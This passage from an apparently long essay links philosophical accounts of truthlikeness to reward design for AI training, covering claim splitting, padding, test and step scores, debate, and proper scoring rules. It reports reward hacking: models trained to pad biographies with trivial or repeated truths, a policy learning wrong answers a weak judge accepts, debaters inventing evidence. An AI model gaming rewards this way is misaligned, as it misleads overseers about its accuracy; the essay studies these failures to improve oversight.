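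However, the reward depends on which answer scores higher, and that can change even between good splitters. In Wanner and colleagues' results, the model Alpaca 65B leads InstructGPT 44.0% to 40.1% with the Russell-based prompt but trails it 42.8% to 43.2% with the WiCE prompt.

One response is to look for the best way to split text into claims. Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts consist of one thing having a property or of things standing in a relation, and Wanner and colleagues wrote their example splits to match. They compare splitters by counting how many of each one's claims the original sentence supports, which favours fine splits that add nothing to what the sentence says. The Russell-based prompt did best, with 42.3 supported claims per biography. But a splitter that repeated claims would also score well. *DecMetrics* (2025) assesses splits on completeness, correctness and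 how much distinct information the claims carry. Russell's theory also doesn't settle which properties and relations are basic, so Miller's argument still applies.

The main problem with splitting a text into claims is probably that the same text can be split faithfully in many ways, rather than that the splitter makes outright mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same scoring program twice, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the texts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims, in which only one misstated the original text and another 13 were accurate but needed the surrounding text to make sense.

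In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to make scores depend less on the size of each claim. Their example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If this is treated as one claim, a wrong year makes it all false and it scores zero. If it is split up completely, the population claim loses its date and a checker can't verify it properly. TriQua checks the core fact (France's population is 64.5 million) together with its qualifiers (in 2026, excluding overseas departments), then scores each part separately and counts repeated parts only once. The sentence scores 2/3 if only the year is wrong.

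On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. The gain is modest, and the human scores were also shares of short claims, so the test partly measures agreement with one way of splitting text into claims. TriQua also gives the core fact no more weight than a qualifier, so the sentence would still get 2/3 if the population were wrong by a factor of a hundred but the year and the exclusion were right.

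A trainer can avoid the splitting problem by giving credit only when the checker finds no error. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this reward for comparison. The text that scored 4/5, 4/7 or 6/7 then scores 0 however anyone splits it. But every other text with an error also scores 0, so the trainer can no longer tell one wrong answer from another.

### Padding a text with easy truths

A writer can also raise the share of true claims without correcting any errors. Suppose a biography makes two claims, one true and one false, and scores 1/2. If the writer adds eight trivial truths, such as that the person was born and had parents, the score rises to 9/10. Including recall in the score increases the gain from padding. With K at 20, the padding raises F1@K from about 0.09 to 0.60, because each trivial truth also counts towards the target of 20 true claims.

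In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily models can score well by stating obvious or repeated facts. They asked a version of ChatGPT to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words, and the result scored 81.5%. They also trained two models, Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to write biographies full of such facts.

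| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, writing normally | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without a correction, GPT-2 stating the obvious beats Mistral 7B writing normally by 28 points.

The correction, Core, selects which claims to count before anyone checks them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes repetition. It weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only obvious truths, such as that the subject is a person and breathes, and keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight. The weighting revives Popper's idea that an improbable claim has more content, and the ban on implied claims partly serves the same purpose as the relevance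 criteria that philosophers use.

Core can also score a combined claim instead of the parts it was split into. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, FActScore can give it half credit because one of the two claims is true. Core gives it no credit, because it keeps the combined claim when the two outcomes are far less likely together than separately.

Core also lowered the scores of ordinary texts. A related score for Mistral's normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of the lost credit was presumably for background that a reader would want.

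Surprising truths can also be padding if they are irrelevant to the question, so Jiang and colleagues add an optional relevance check. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers they studied. When they stopped giving credit for such claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for more general factual questions. These figures probably overstate the problem, since two of the authors checked a sample by hand and agreed with only 55 percent of the removals.

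The hand check also showed that "unsupported" often does not mean "false". The human judges agreed with VeriScore on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. VeriScore may mark an accurate claim about an obscure person as unsupported just because the search found no page that mentions it.

The exact form of a reward can encourage padding too. One that Amatya and colleagues studied includes the term

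supported claims / (1 + all claims)

where the 1 prevents division by zero. A text with one supported claim out of two gets 1/3, while a text with ten out of twenty gets about 0.48. The two are equally accurate, but the longer one earns more. How a score treats texts with no claims can matter even more. One model in the study mostly gave answers of a single word, and its precision was 0.10 if texts without claims counted as zero and 0.78 if they were left out.

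### The share of software tests passed

For computer programs, the natural score is

tests passed / all tests

where each test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers from smallest to largest, and there are ten tests with no repeated numbers. Three of the lists are already in order. A program that returns every list unchanged scores 3/10, and a program that sorts from largest to smallest scores 0.

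The fraction of tests passed is a likeness measure in which every test is a feature, so it depends heavily on the choice of tests. If the test writer added 90 already sorted lists, the program that does nothing would score 93/100. But unlike with a biography, the model can't pad the score itself unless it can change the tests.

The score doesn't measure how a program behaves on untested inputs. A program that merely stores the ten expected outputs would pass every test but fail to sort any other input. The score also doesn't measure how much work it would take to fix a program. Changing one symbol might repair the program that sorts in the wrong direction, while the one that returns its input unchanged needs to be rewritten from scratch.

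### Wrong answers in mathematics

Mathematics is a special problem for accounts of truthlikeness, because a false answer to a mathematical question could not have been true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Truthlikeness* gives the example of "7 + 5 = 13" and "7 + 5 = 113". The second seems further from the truth, but neither is true in any possible situation.

Accounts based on possible situations therefore treat the two equations alike, and some of the results are absurd. The average distance is undefined because neither equation leaves any situations open, so the calculation divides by zero. The sum of the distances is 0, the same score as the complete truth. Counting the situations on which an answer and the truth differ gives 1, which is better than the 2 that every false complete answer about the weather received. Comparing consequences doesn't help either, since in standard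 logic each equation, combined with the rules of arithmetic, implies every statement.

Sorensen (2007), in *Logically Equivalent—But Closer to the Truth*, uses mathematical falsehoods and inconsistent scientific theories to argue that two statements can differ in truthlikeness even if they imply the same things, contrary to the common view. If Sorensen is right, a measure of truthlikeness has to depend on more than the situations in which a statement is true.

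Trainers already rank false answers by how wrong they are. The shortest-route problem is mathematical, so a claim that a wrong route is shortest is necessarily false. The formula still ranks wrong routes by comparing their lengths. Similarly, one can treat every whole number as a possible answer to "7 + 5" and measure its distance from 12, so "13" is off by 1 and "113" is off by 101.

Numerical distance is often a poor guide to how close someone came to solving a problem. Suppose a long calculation ends with 500 − 3 × (−100), which is 800. A student who makes only one sign error gets 200, which is off by 600. A student who guesses 790 without doing any work is off by only 10.

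### Credit for steps and rubrics

The usual alternative is to score the working:

correct steps / all steps

Suppose the student with the sign error wrote six lines and made the error in the fifth. If a line counts as correct when it follows from the one before, the solution scores 5/6, because the last line correctly works out 500 − 300. If every line has to be true, it scores 4/6. Under either rule, it scores higher than the guess, which has no steps to reward.

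Step credit is like the philosophical accounts that treat an answer as a set of parts, and it has the same weakness as claim-by-claim scoring. If the student splits each of the four good lines into two, the stricter score rises from 4/6 to 8/10. Step credit also doesn't measure whether the steps make progress toward the correct answer. A solution that starts from a false assumption but makes no other errors can get nearly full marks.

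A rubric avoids the splitting problem by fixing the parts in advance. It lists what a good solution should contain and assigns points to each item. The score is the points earned divided by the points available. A rubric for a proof might give 2 points for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 3 for proving the key lemma and 2 for deriving the result from it. A proof that assumes the lemma but completes the other two steps gets 4/7, regardless of its length.

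A rubric's author has to decide how much each part of an answer is worth. The weighted score can still mislead, because a proof without its key lemma proves nothing, and proving that lemma may be nearly all of the difficulty. A rubric can also penalise a correct method its author didn't think of, unless the grader is free to depart from it.

Step and rubric scores are only as reliable as the judge that assigns them. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *CoRPO* that language models used as judges often give poorly calibrated scores, even on tasks where a solution is objectively right or wrong. A correct solution can score below the level meant to indicate correctness. They set a minimum score for correctness and do not encourage solutions below it, but they acknowledge that how to set this minimum when scores are unreliable is an open question. Their warning concerns scores for whole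 solutions. Grading each step is a more limited task, but it gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on the scoring formula. Suppose a judge has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step. If the score is the share of steps the judge accepts, a perfect ten-step solution loses credit for only half a step on average. If credit stops at the first rejected step, the judge will cut the same solution short about 40 percent of the time.

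## Judging closeness when the truth is unknown

Critics of truthlikeness object that a measure of closeness is unnecessary if we can find out the truth and unusable if we can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this dilemma to Laudan, Cohen and Newton-Smith.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) makes the first half of this point about training, arguing that if correct labels existed, a trainer would use them instead of relying on a model's judgment. But such labels don't rank wrong answers, so this half is weaker for a trainer, and the second half is harder to answer.

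### Estimating closeness from probabilities

Niiniluoto proposed in 1977 that an overseer who can't measure closeness can still estimate it. We can't directly observe a coin's chance of landing heads either, but we can estimate it well by tossing the coin repeatedly.

Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, gives the estimate as a weighted average. The overseer takes each complete answer in turn, supposes that it is the true one, and works out how close the answer under review would then be. The weights are the probabilities of the complete answers on the evidence:

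expected closeness of A = sum over all complete answers C of (probability of C × closeness of A if C is true)

Expected distance works the same way, except that lower is better. Suppose an overseer knows that exactly one of the features hot, rainy and windy is absent, and thinks each is equally likely to be absent. Three complete answers are still possible. The table shows the distance from each of these three to several candidate answers, using the average distance when a candidate leaves more than one possibility open.

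| Answer | If it is cold, rainy and windy | If it is hot, dry and windy | If it is hot, rainy and still | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Hot, dry and windy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Hot, rainy and still | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Exactly one feature is absent | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Hot or not hot | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

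The best answer in the table is "hot, rainy and windy", the only one the overseer knows to be false. It is certain to contain exactly one error. Each of the three answers that could be true has a one in three chance of containing no errors and a two in three chance of containing two.

The known falsehood also scores better than "exactly one feature is absent", which is true and states everything the overseer knows. This result depends on the rule for scoring incomplete answers. With equal weights, Niiniluoto's scaled min-sum formula reverses it, giving the true answer a distance of 0.17 and the known falsehood 0.21. But the known falsehood still scores better than each of the three guesses that could be true, whatever the weights.

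Expected closeness here favours an answer known to be false over a guess that could be true. Whether a trainer should want that depends on what the answer is for. Someone packing for a trip might be happy with a description that is sure to be right about two features out of three. But if the three features were the settings of a lock, a combination known to be wrong would never open it, while a guess among the remaining possibilities would open it a third of the time. A right/wrong reward would favour the guess.

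The expected number of errors in a complete answer is the sum of each claim's probability of being wrong. In the example, each feature has a 1/3 chance of being absent, so "hot, rainy and windy" has an expected 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 error. Changing "hot" to "cold" raises the sum to 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. An overseer can therefore estimate how far a long answer is from the truth by judging its claims one at a time. However, an impossible answer can have the fewest expected errors, because each claim can be probable even when the claims can't all be true together.

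The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities. Suppose an overseer assigns a probability of 0.8 to twelve planets and 0.2 to eight. The expected distance of "nine" is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and that of "eleven" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The overseer will label "eleven" as less wrong, but there are eight planets, so "nine" is closer.

Niiniluoto accepts this and distinguishes real progress, an increase in actual closeness to the truth, from estimated progress, an increase in expected closeness. Critics complain that the estimate isn't objective because it changes with the evidence. Niiniluoto replies that every claim about the truth is fallible in the same way, and that the most we can ask is for the estimate to approach the real value as suitable evidence accumulates.

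The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expected Truthlikeness* describes a case where the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the real value. The question must be about which of a finite number of kinds of thing exist, and examples of every existing kind must eventually turn up. This result is somewhat reassuring for a scientist who keeps collecting observations, but less so for an overseer who labels each pair of answers only once.

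### Settling only the point of difference

An overseer can often rank two answers without having a probability for every complete answer. In Tichý's weather example, learning that it is rainy is enough to rank "cold, rainy and windy" above "cold, dry and windy". If two biographies differ only in the year of birth, checking that year is enough to rank them, even if everything else is unchecked.

The check can be useful even when it is inconclusive. An overseer who is 80 percent sure that it is rainy expects the first weather answer to have 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 fewer errors than the second. If that confidence is well founded, the overseer will label such pairs correctly 80 percent of the time.

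Comparing answers that differ on several points takes more work, but the overseer doesn't always have to check every point. Suppose two biographies disagree about five equally important facts, and on each fact one biography is right. Once the overseer finds that the same biography is right about three of them, the other two can't change the ranking.

Besides needing a fixed framework, this method shows only which answer is closer to the truth, not how close it is. The biography with the right year of birth might be wrong about everything else. This limitation doesn't matter for a preference label, which records only which answer is better, but it matters if the trainer wants a score.

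### When a true correction makes an answer worse

Even if partial truths are enough to rank two answers, adding a truth to an answer does not always improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Suppose someone believes that there are either 7 or 100 planets, and then learns the truth that there are more than 7. Combining the two leaves only 100. The average distance from the true number, 8, rises from 46.5 to 92, and the min-max average and min-sum also get worse.

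The new information was true, but it removed the better of the two possibilities. The same thing can happen with the weather. If it is hot, rainy and windy, the claim "either hot, dry and windy, or cold, rainy and still" has an average of 1.5 errors. Adding that it is rainy leaves only "cold, rainy and still", which has two.

Both of these answers link their claims, so correcting one changes the others. A list of separate claims is safer, because under the average every true addition or correction brings it closer to the truth. Most of a biography can therefore be corrected piece by piece, but a diagnosis or an explanation often can't, because its parts depend on one another.

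A sensible person who hears that there are more than seven planets might give up the original belief instead of concluding that there are a hundred. Whether a true correction helps depends partly on how the person revises the rest of the answer, so an overseer who rewards a policy for accepting true corrections should also check the revised answer.

### What debate promises

An overseer often can't judge even the point on which two answers differ without help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI models provide this help by arguing with each other. Both models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one wins. One model's gain is the other's loss, and both are trained to win.

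The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the hypothesis holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a judge could settle a question too large to check directly. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose one model, Alice, says there are 26. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range, perhaps 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The first figure is right, so the other model, Bob, challenges the second. Alice then has to split that half in two, and Bob again picks the part with the error. After several rounds, Alice is defending the claim that one number, such as 91, is prime. The judge checks that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the true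 count, Bob would have had no error to pursue.

Later theory extends this to claims that rest on less clear-cut evidence. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds and will catch her at least a quarter of the time (1/6 divided by 2/3). Repeating the debate makes it very likely that he catches her at least once.

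If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. For claims that can be broken down without this weakness, Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win if the claim is correct and an honest Bob can almost always win if it is not, whatever the other side does.

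### When both debaters are wrong

These results concern whether a single claim is true, not which of two false claims is closer to the truth. Suppose Alice says there are seven planets and Bob says there are a hundred. Bob can honestly refute Alice by pointing out an eighth planet, and Alice can honestly refute Bob by challenging him to name a ninth. The winner may therefore depend on whose answer the judge examines first.

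Rewarding the more truthful debater can still favor the worse answer. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing," but the debater with the worse answer may be the one who says it. If the judge is considering only 7 and 100 as the number of planets, Bob's true statement that there are more than seven leads the judge to choose 100.

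A model that gave the true answer and defended it would beat both Alice and Bob, so in theory training should prevent such debates. But the policy can almost never find and defend the true answer on the questions where a trainer most needs to compare wrong ones.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday, a question whose answers are better or worse rather than true or false. If the judge can rank any two destinations, a debater can beat every suggestion except the best by naming a better one. The same would work for false answers if the judge could already tell which of two was less wrong, but the overseer lacks that ability.

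A more promising approach is to debate which answer is closer to the truth. "Seven is closer to the truth than a hundred" is either true or false, so one side must be right. It is also easier to settle than the original question. Seven is closer if the true number is below the midpoint, 53.5, so the debaters only have to argue about whether there are more than 53 planets. If the answers are made up of separate claims, they could argue only about the claims that differ.

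The guarantees of Li and colleagues could then apply, but probably only when one answer is clearly better. If one answer gets 50 features right and another gets 49, correcting the verdict on one feature could produce a tie or reverse the order. The argument that the first answer is closer would then be as fragile as the argument from 50 papers out of 99. Someone also has to settle the features and weights before the debate, or the debaters will argue about those instead.

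Even when one debater is right, competition alone doesn't guarantee that the judge learns anything. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) study debates about yes/no questions, where an ideal judge could be right whenever either model is. They prove that there is always a stable outcome in which the debaters' messages are unrelated to the truth, so the judge does no better than without a debate. In their experiments on finding errors in model responses, competing debaters often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. Debaters who were asked to supply each other's missing evidence did better. This cooperative approach might work particularly well when both answers are wrong, since neither debater can honestly defend its whole answer but each may know something the other doesn't.

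The judge's mistakes are a further problem. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns. They also find cases where adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

### Experiments that give one side the truth

Recent experiments mostly test debates in which one side is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote a true and a false statement about each of 100 subtopics in science and technology. In each debate, one debater defended the true statement and the other the false one. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with the wrong general view of the topic.

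Human judges picked the true statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. A single adviser arguing for one statement did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the fall was not statistically significant. The gain for humans is encouraging, but their final accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points above the 50 percent expected from random choice.

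Other experiments involve only one candidate answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions, while a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell as training continued. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed high much longer.

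The critic in this set-up doesn't need a rival answer, which avoids the problem of two false ones. But the reward is the share of eight verdicts in the policy's favour, so wrong answers can still earn different amounts. A wrong answer that convinces the judge three times out of eight gets 0.375, and one that never does gets 0. The difference reflects how convincing the answers are, not how close they are to the truth. When the correct answer is 12, a solution that ends in 113 could earn more than one that ends in 13 if its mistake is harder to spot.

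Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposed answer. When the critic agrees with a wrong answer, both sides are wrong, but the judge can still reject the answer. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three of the five debater-judge pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than when the proposer argued alone. The other two pairings showed no benefit. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

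In none of these experiments did two debaters defend different false answers while a judge decided which was less wrong. Yao and colleagues had models compare pairs of wrong answers without a debate, and the models' choices agreed with the team's formulas at best about 71 percent of the time. We don't yet know how much debate would improve on that. The experiments with a critic give some reason for optimism, because they show that criticism can help a judge find errors, which is also necessary for ranking two false answers.

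### Recording that neither answer is right

Many judging procedures require a winner even when both answers are wrong. A typical example is the standard prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which tells a model to select the output with the correct answer and forbids it to reply "both" or "neither". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) criticises a labelling process that "forces a pair even when both responses fail with different errors".

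A forced choice can be the right label for a pair of wrong answers, since "nine" planets is closer to the truth than "nine billion", but it doesn't record that the better answer was also wrong. The table shows what different kinds of verdict record about four pairs of answers to "How many planets are there?"

| Pair | Forced choice | Choice with ties | Choice with ties and "both bad" | Verdict on each answer, plus a comparison |
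|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight" and "nine" | "Eight" | "Eight" | "Eight" | One right; "eight" closer |
| "Nine" and "nine billion" | "Nine" | "Nine" | "Nine" or "both bad" | Both wrong; "nine" closer |
| "Seven" and "nine" | Either | Tie | "Both bad" | Both wrong; equally close |
| "Eight" and "8" | Either | Tie | Tie | Both right; equally close |

A forced choice gives the first two pairs the same kind of label, although the winner is right in one and wrong in the other. Allowing ties doesn't fix this, and it also gives two equally wrong answers the same label as two right ones. A "both bad" option separates those cases. But if it is an alternative to naming a winner, a rater who picks it for "nine" and "nine billion" can't also record that "nine" is closer. Only the last column records both that the two answers are wrong and which one is closer.

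Some collections of human ratings let users mark both responses as bad. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of about 140,000 conversations in which users compared the responses of two models and voted for one model, a tie or "both bad". By contrast, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* codes each rating as 1, 0 or 0.5, with 0.5 for a tie and no separate value for two bad responses.

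Even when raters can vote "both bad", the scoring may treat that vote as a tie. A comment in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes code that ranks chatbots by Elo score, the system used for chess players. The code counts both a tie and a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model. A stronger model expected to score 0.75 against a weaker one therefore loses points to it whenever raters vote "both bad". That is reasonable for a ranking, since the stronger model did no better than its opponent, but a trainer who had only the half points couldn't tell which questions both models had failed.

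How often an AI judge reports a tie depends greatly on how it is asked. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time gave both responses the same score in 67 percent of pairs. When asked directly which of two responses was better, it almost always chose one, and its choice was often useful. Separate scores can show that two answers are both bad, but they are often too coarse to rank them. A direct comparison ranks them, but it may produce a preference when there is no real difference, and it doesn't show whether either answer is good.

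Yao and colleagues guard against such arbitrary preferences by asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. They label a pair 1 if the first answer is less wrong, −1 if the second is, and 0 if the judge can't tell which is less wrong, as when its verdict changes with the order. They drop the zeros before training, so the policy learns nothing from pairs such as "seven" and "nine", which seems better than teaching it a random preference.

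A trainer can avoid forcing a choice by judging each answer separately before comparing them. *VeRA* (2026), a paper about producing verified reasoning problems, includes a test of the first step. A debate system accepted or rejected 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, each with one correct candidate. It wrongly accepted an average of 3.0 answers per run, compared with 24.7 for a single AI judge. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the debates used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one.

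The system was less reliable when it rejected answers. It rejected an average of 21 of the 58 correct candidates per run, about 36 percent. So when such a system rejects both answers in a pair, one of them may still be right, and comparing them may identify it.

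## Scoring confidence and abstention

When every answer to a question is wrong, an overseer can still separate them by how confident the policy was in each. Suppose the policy states a probability that its answer is correct. The most common way to score this number is the Brier penalty:

(stated confidence − truth value)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth value, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A false answer stated with confidence 0.9 therefore loses 0.81, while one stated with confidence 0.3 loses 0.09.

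This penalty is smaller when the policy is less confident in a false answer, no matter how far the answer is from the truth. If the policy says "nine planets" with confidence 0.9 and "nine billion planets" with confidence 0.3, the wild guess is penalized much less than the near miss. A trainer may well want to reward both honest doubt and small errors, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to do so with a single score.

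### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier penalty is strictly proper. If an answer has probability p of being right and the policy reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is smallest when q equals p.

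Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose a trainer penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and truth value instead of the squared difference. A policy that is right 70 percent of the time then has an average penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so training would teach it to overstate its confidence.

The main alternative to the Brier penalty is the logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth. This rule is also strictly proper, but its penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when a report gives the truth a probability of zero.

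### Spreading probability over several answers

A policy can also give a probability to each complete answer. Suppose a quantity can be any whole number from 1 to 5, and the true value is 3. The Brier penalty is the sum of the squared errors in the five probabilities. If a policy puts all its probability on 4, the penalty is 1 for giving no probability to 3 plus 1 for giving it all to 4, a total of 2. If it puts all its probability on 5, the penalty is also 2, although 5 is twice as far from the truth.

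The ranked probability score fixes this by applying the Brier penalty to the statements "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on. If the true answer is 3, a forecast certain of 4 is wrong only about "at most 3", so it scores 1. A forecast certain of 5 is also wrong about "at most 4", so it scores 2. The score is proper because it is a sum of proper penalties with fixed weights.

The table gives both scores and the average distance from the truth for several reports. The average distance extends Tichý and Oddie's average to probabilities. Lower numbers are better.

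| Report | Brier over the five values | Ranked probability score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Certain of 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half on 2, half on 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half on 1, half on 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Half on 1, half on 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| One fifth on each value | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

In *Scoring in Context*, Douven traces the ranked probability score to a 1969 paper by Epstein and credits Murphy with proving in the same year that it is strictly proper. In Douven's example, three colleagues predict a student's grade, and each gives C, the actual grade, a probability of 0.4. David puts 0.5 on B and 0.1 on A, Emma puts 0.1 on B and 0.5 on A, and Frank puts 0.3 on each. The logarithmic rule ties all three, and the Brier penalty ties David with Emma and puts Frank ahead. The ranked probability score, which Douven divides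 by the number of grades minus one, gives penalties of 0.185 for David, 0.225 for Frank and 0.305 for Emma. That order seems right, since David put most of his misplaced probability on B, which is only one grade off.

### Why honesty and closeness conflict

If the truth is 3, the ranked probability score (lower is better) is still, oddly, 0.5 for an even split between 2 and 4 but 1 for certainty in 4, although 2 and 4 are equally close to the truth and neither report gives the truth any probability.

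Oddie regards this as a failure of accuracy. Under his Proximity principle, a plain statement is never closer to the truth than the closest possibility it leaves open. Under the version for probabilities, moving all of a report's probability onto the answer closest to the truth, among those it allows, must not make the report less accurate. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, he proves that no proper rule of a broad kind can satisfy both this requirement and the probability version of Substitution.

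The proof assumes that the penalty for a single statement rises as the statement's probability moves away from its truth value, and that the penalty is symmetric between a statement and its denial. It also assumes that penalties are bounded, with a maximum we can set at 1, and additive, so a report's total penalty is a weighted sum of its penalties for individual statements. The weights may reflect either how the possibilities within a statement are related or how close the statement is to the truth.

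Oddie's first step concerns the penalty, i, for giving a statement a probability of one half. An undecided person who reports this probability honestly loses i whether the statement is true or false. If they claimed certainty instead, they would lose 0 or 1 with equal chances, an average of 1/2. A proper rule must not make claiming certainty the better choice for them, so i can't exceed 1/2, and Oddie shows that it must be strictly less.

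Now suppose that it is hot and rainy. One person is certain of "hot and dry", and another is evenly split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", each of which contains one error. Because the two answers are mirror images, many statements come in pairs with equal weights, such as "hot" and "rainy". Certainty in "hot and dry" is right about "hot" and wrong about "rainy", so it loses 0 + 1 on this pair. The even split loses i on each statement, and 2i is less than 1. Splitting therefore does better on every such pair with nonzero weight. Proximity rules this out, so all these weights must be zero.

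The statements that keep some weight are not enough on their own. If the weights don't depend on which answer is true, the only useful statements left are "hot if and only if rainy" and its denial. "Cold and dry" gets both right. Moving half the probability from "hot and dry" to "cold and dry", the worst answer, would then improve the score, which violates Proximity again. If the weights do depend on which answer is true, "hot" should weigh more than "cold" because it is closer, but both weights are already zero.

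Allowing unbounded scores doesn't help much. Under the logarithmic rule, certainty in any false answer receives an infinite penalty, so "nine planets" and "nine billion planets" tie again. Oddie leaves open whether a non-additive rule could avoid the problem, but he is not optimistic.

### Ignoring distance on purpose

One way to avoid the conflict is to deny that distance matters in itself. Oddie recounts that in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended Extensionality, the principle that the accuracy of someone's beliefs depends only on how strong they are and whether they are true. Oddie's proof does not assume this principle, and he rejects it.

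Extensionality gives two false beliefs the same score if they are held with equal confidence. Joyce considered the objection that Kepler, who thought the earth's orbit was an ellipse, was closer to the truth than Copernicus, who thought it was a circle. Both were wrong, because the moon and the other planets pull the earth slightly off an ellipse. Joyce replied that Kepler's belief brought true beliefs with it, such as that the earth's average distance from the sun varies with the season, so Kepler's beliefs as a whole would be more accurate.

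Oddie replies with a counting argument much like the one showing that all false complete answers tie under Popper's approach. Unless some statements count for more than others, someone who is certain of a false answer close to the truth gets no more statements right than someone who is certain of a false answer far from it.

The ranked probability score suggests that Joyce was partly right. It scores each "at most k" statement without regard to distance, and distance affects the score only through the choice of statements. But Joyce's principle gives no guidance on how to choose them.

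### Is hedging between wrong answers better?

The most direct reply to Oddie is that Proximity is too strong a requirement. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, the source of the example with values from 1 to 5, argues that one can value both closeness to the truth and how evenly a report spreads its probability over falsehoods. She proves that the two are compatible in the following sense. Suppose two reports give the same probability to the truth and are equally even across the false statements that the rule counts. The ranked probability score then gives a better score to the report that puts its remaining probability closer to the truth.

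A short formula shows how much evenness matters. For equally spaced values, the ranked probability score equals

average distance from the truth − ½ × average distance between two values drawn independently from the report

For an even split between 2 and 4, this gives 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. The second term improves the score when probability is spread out, and this can outweigh closeness to the truth. Starting from certainty in 4, moving half the probability to 1, which is further from the truth, improves the score from 1 to 0.75. An even split between 1 and 5, the two worst values, ties with certainty in 4.

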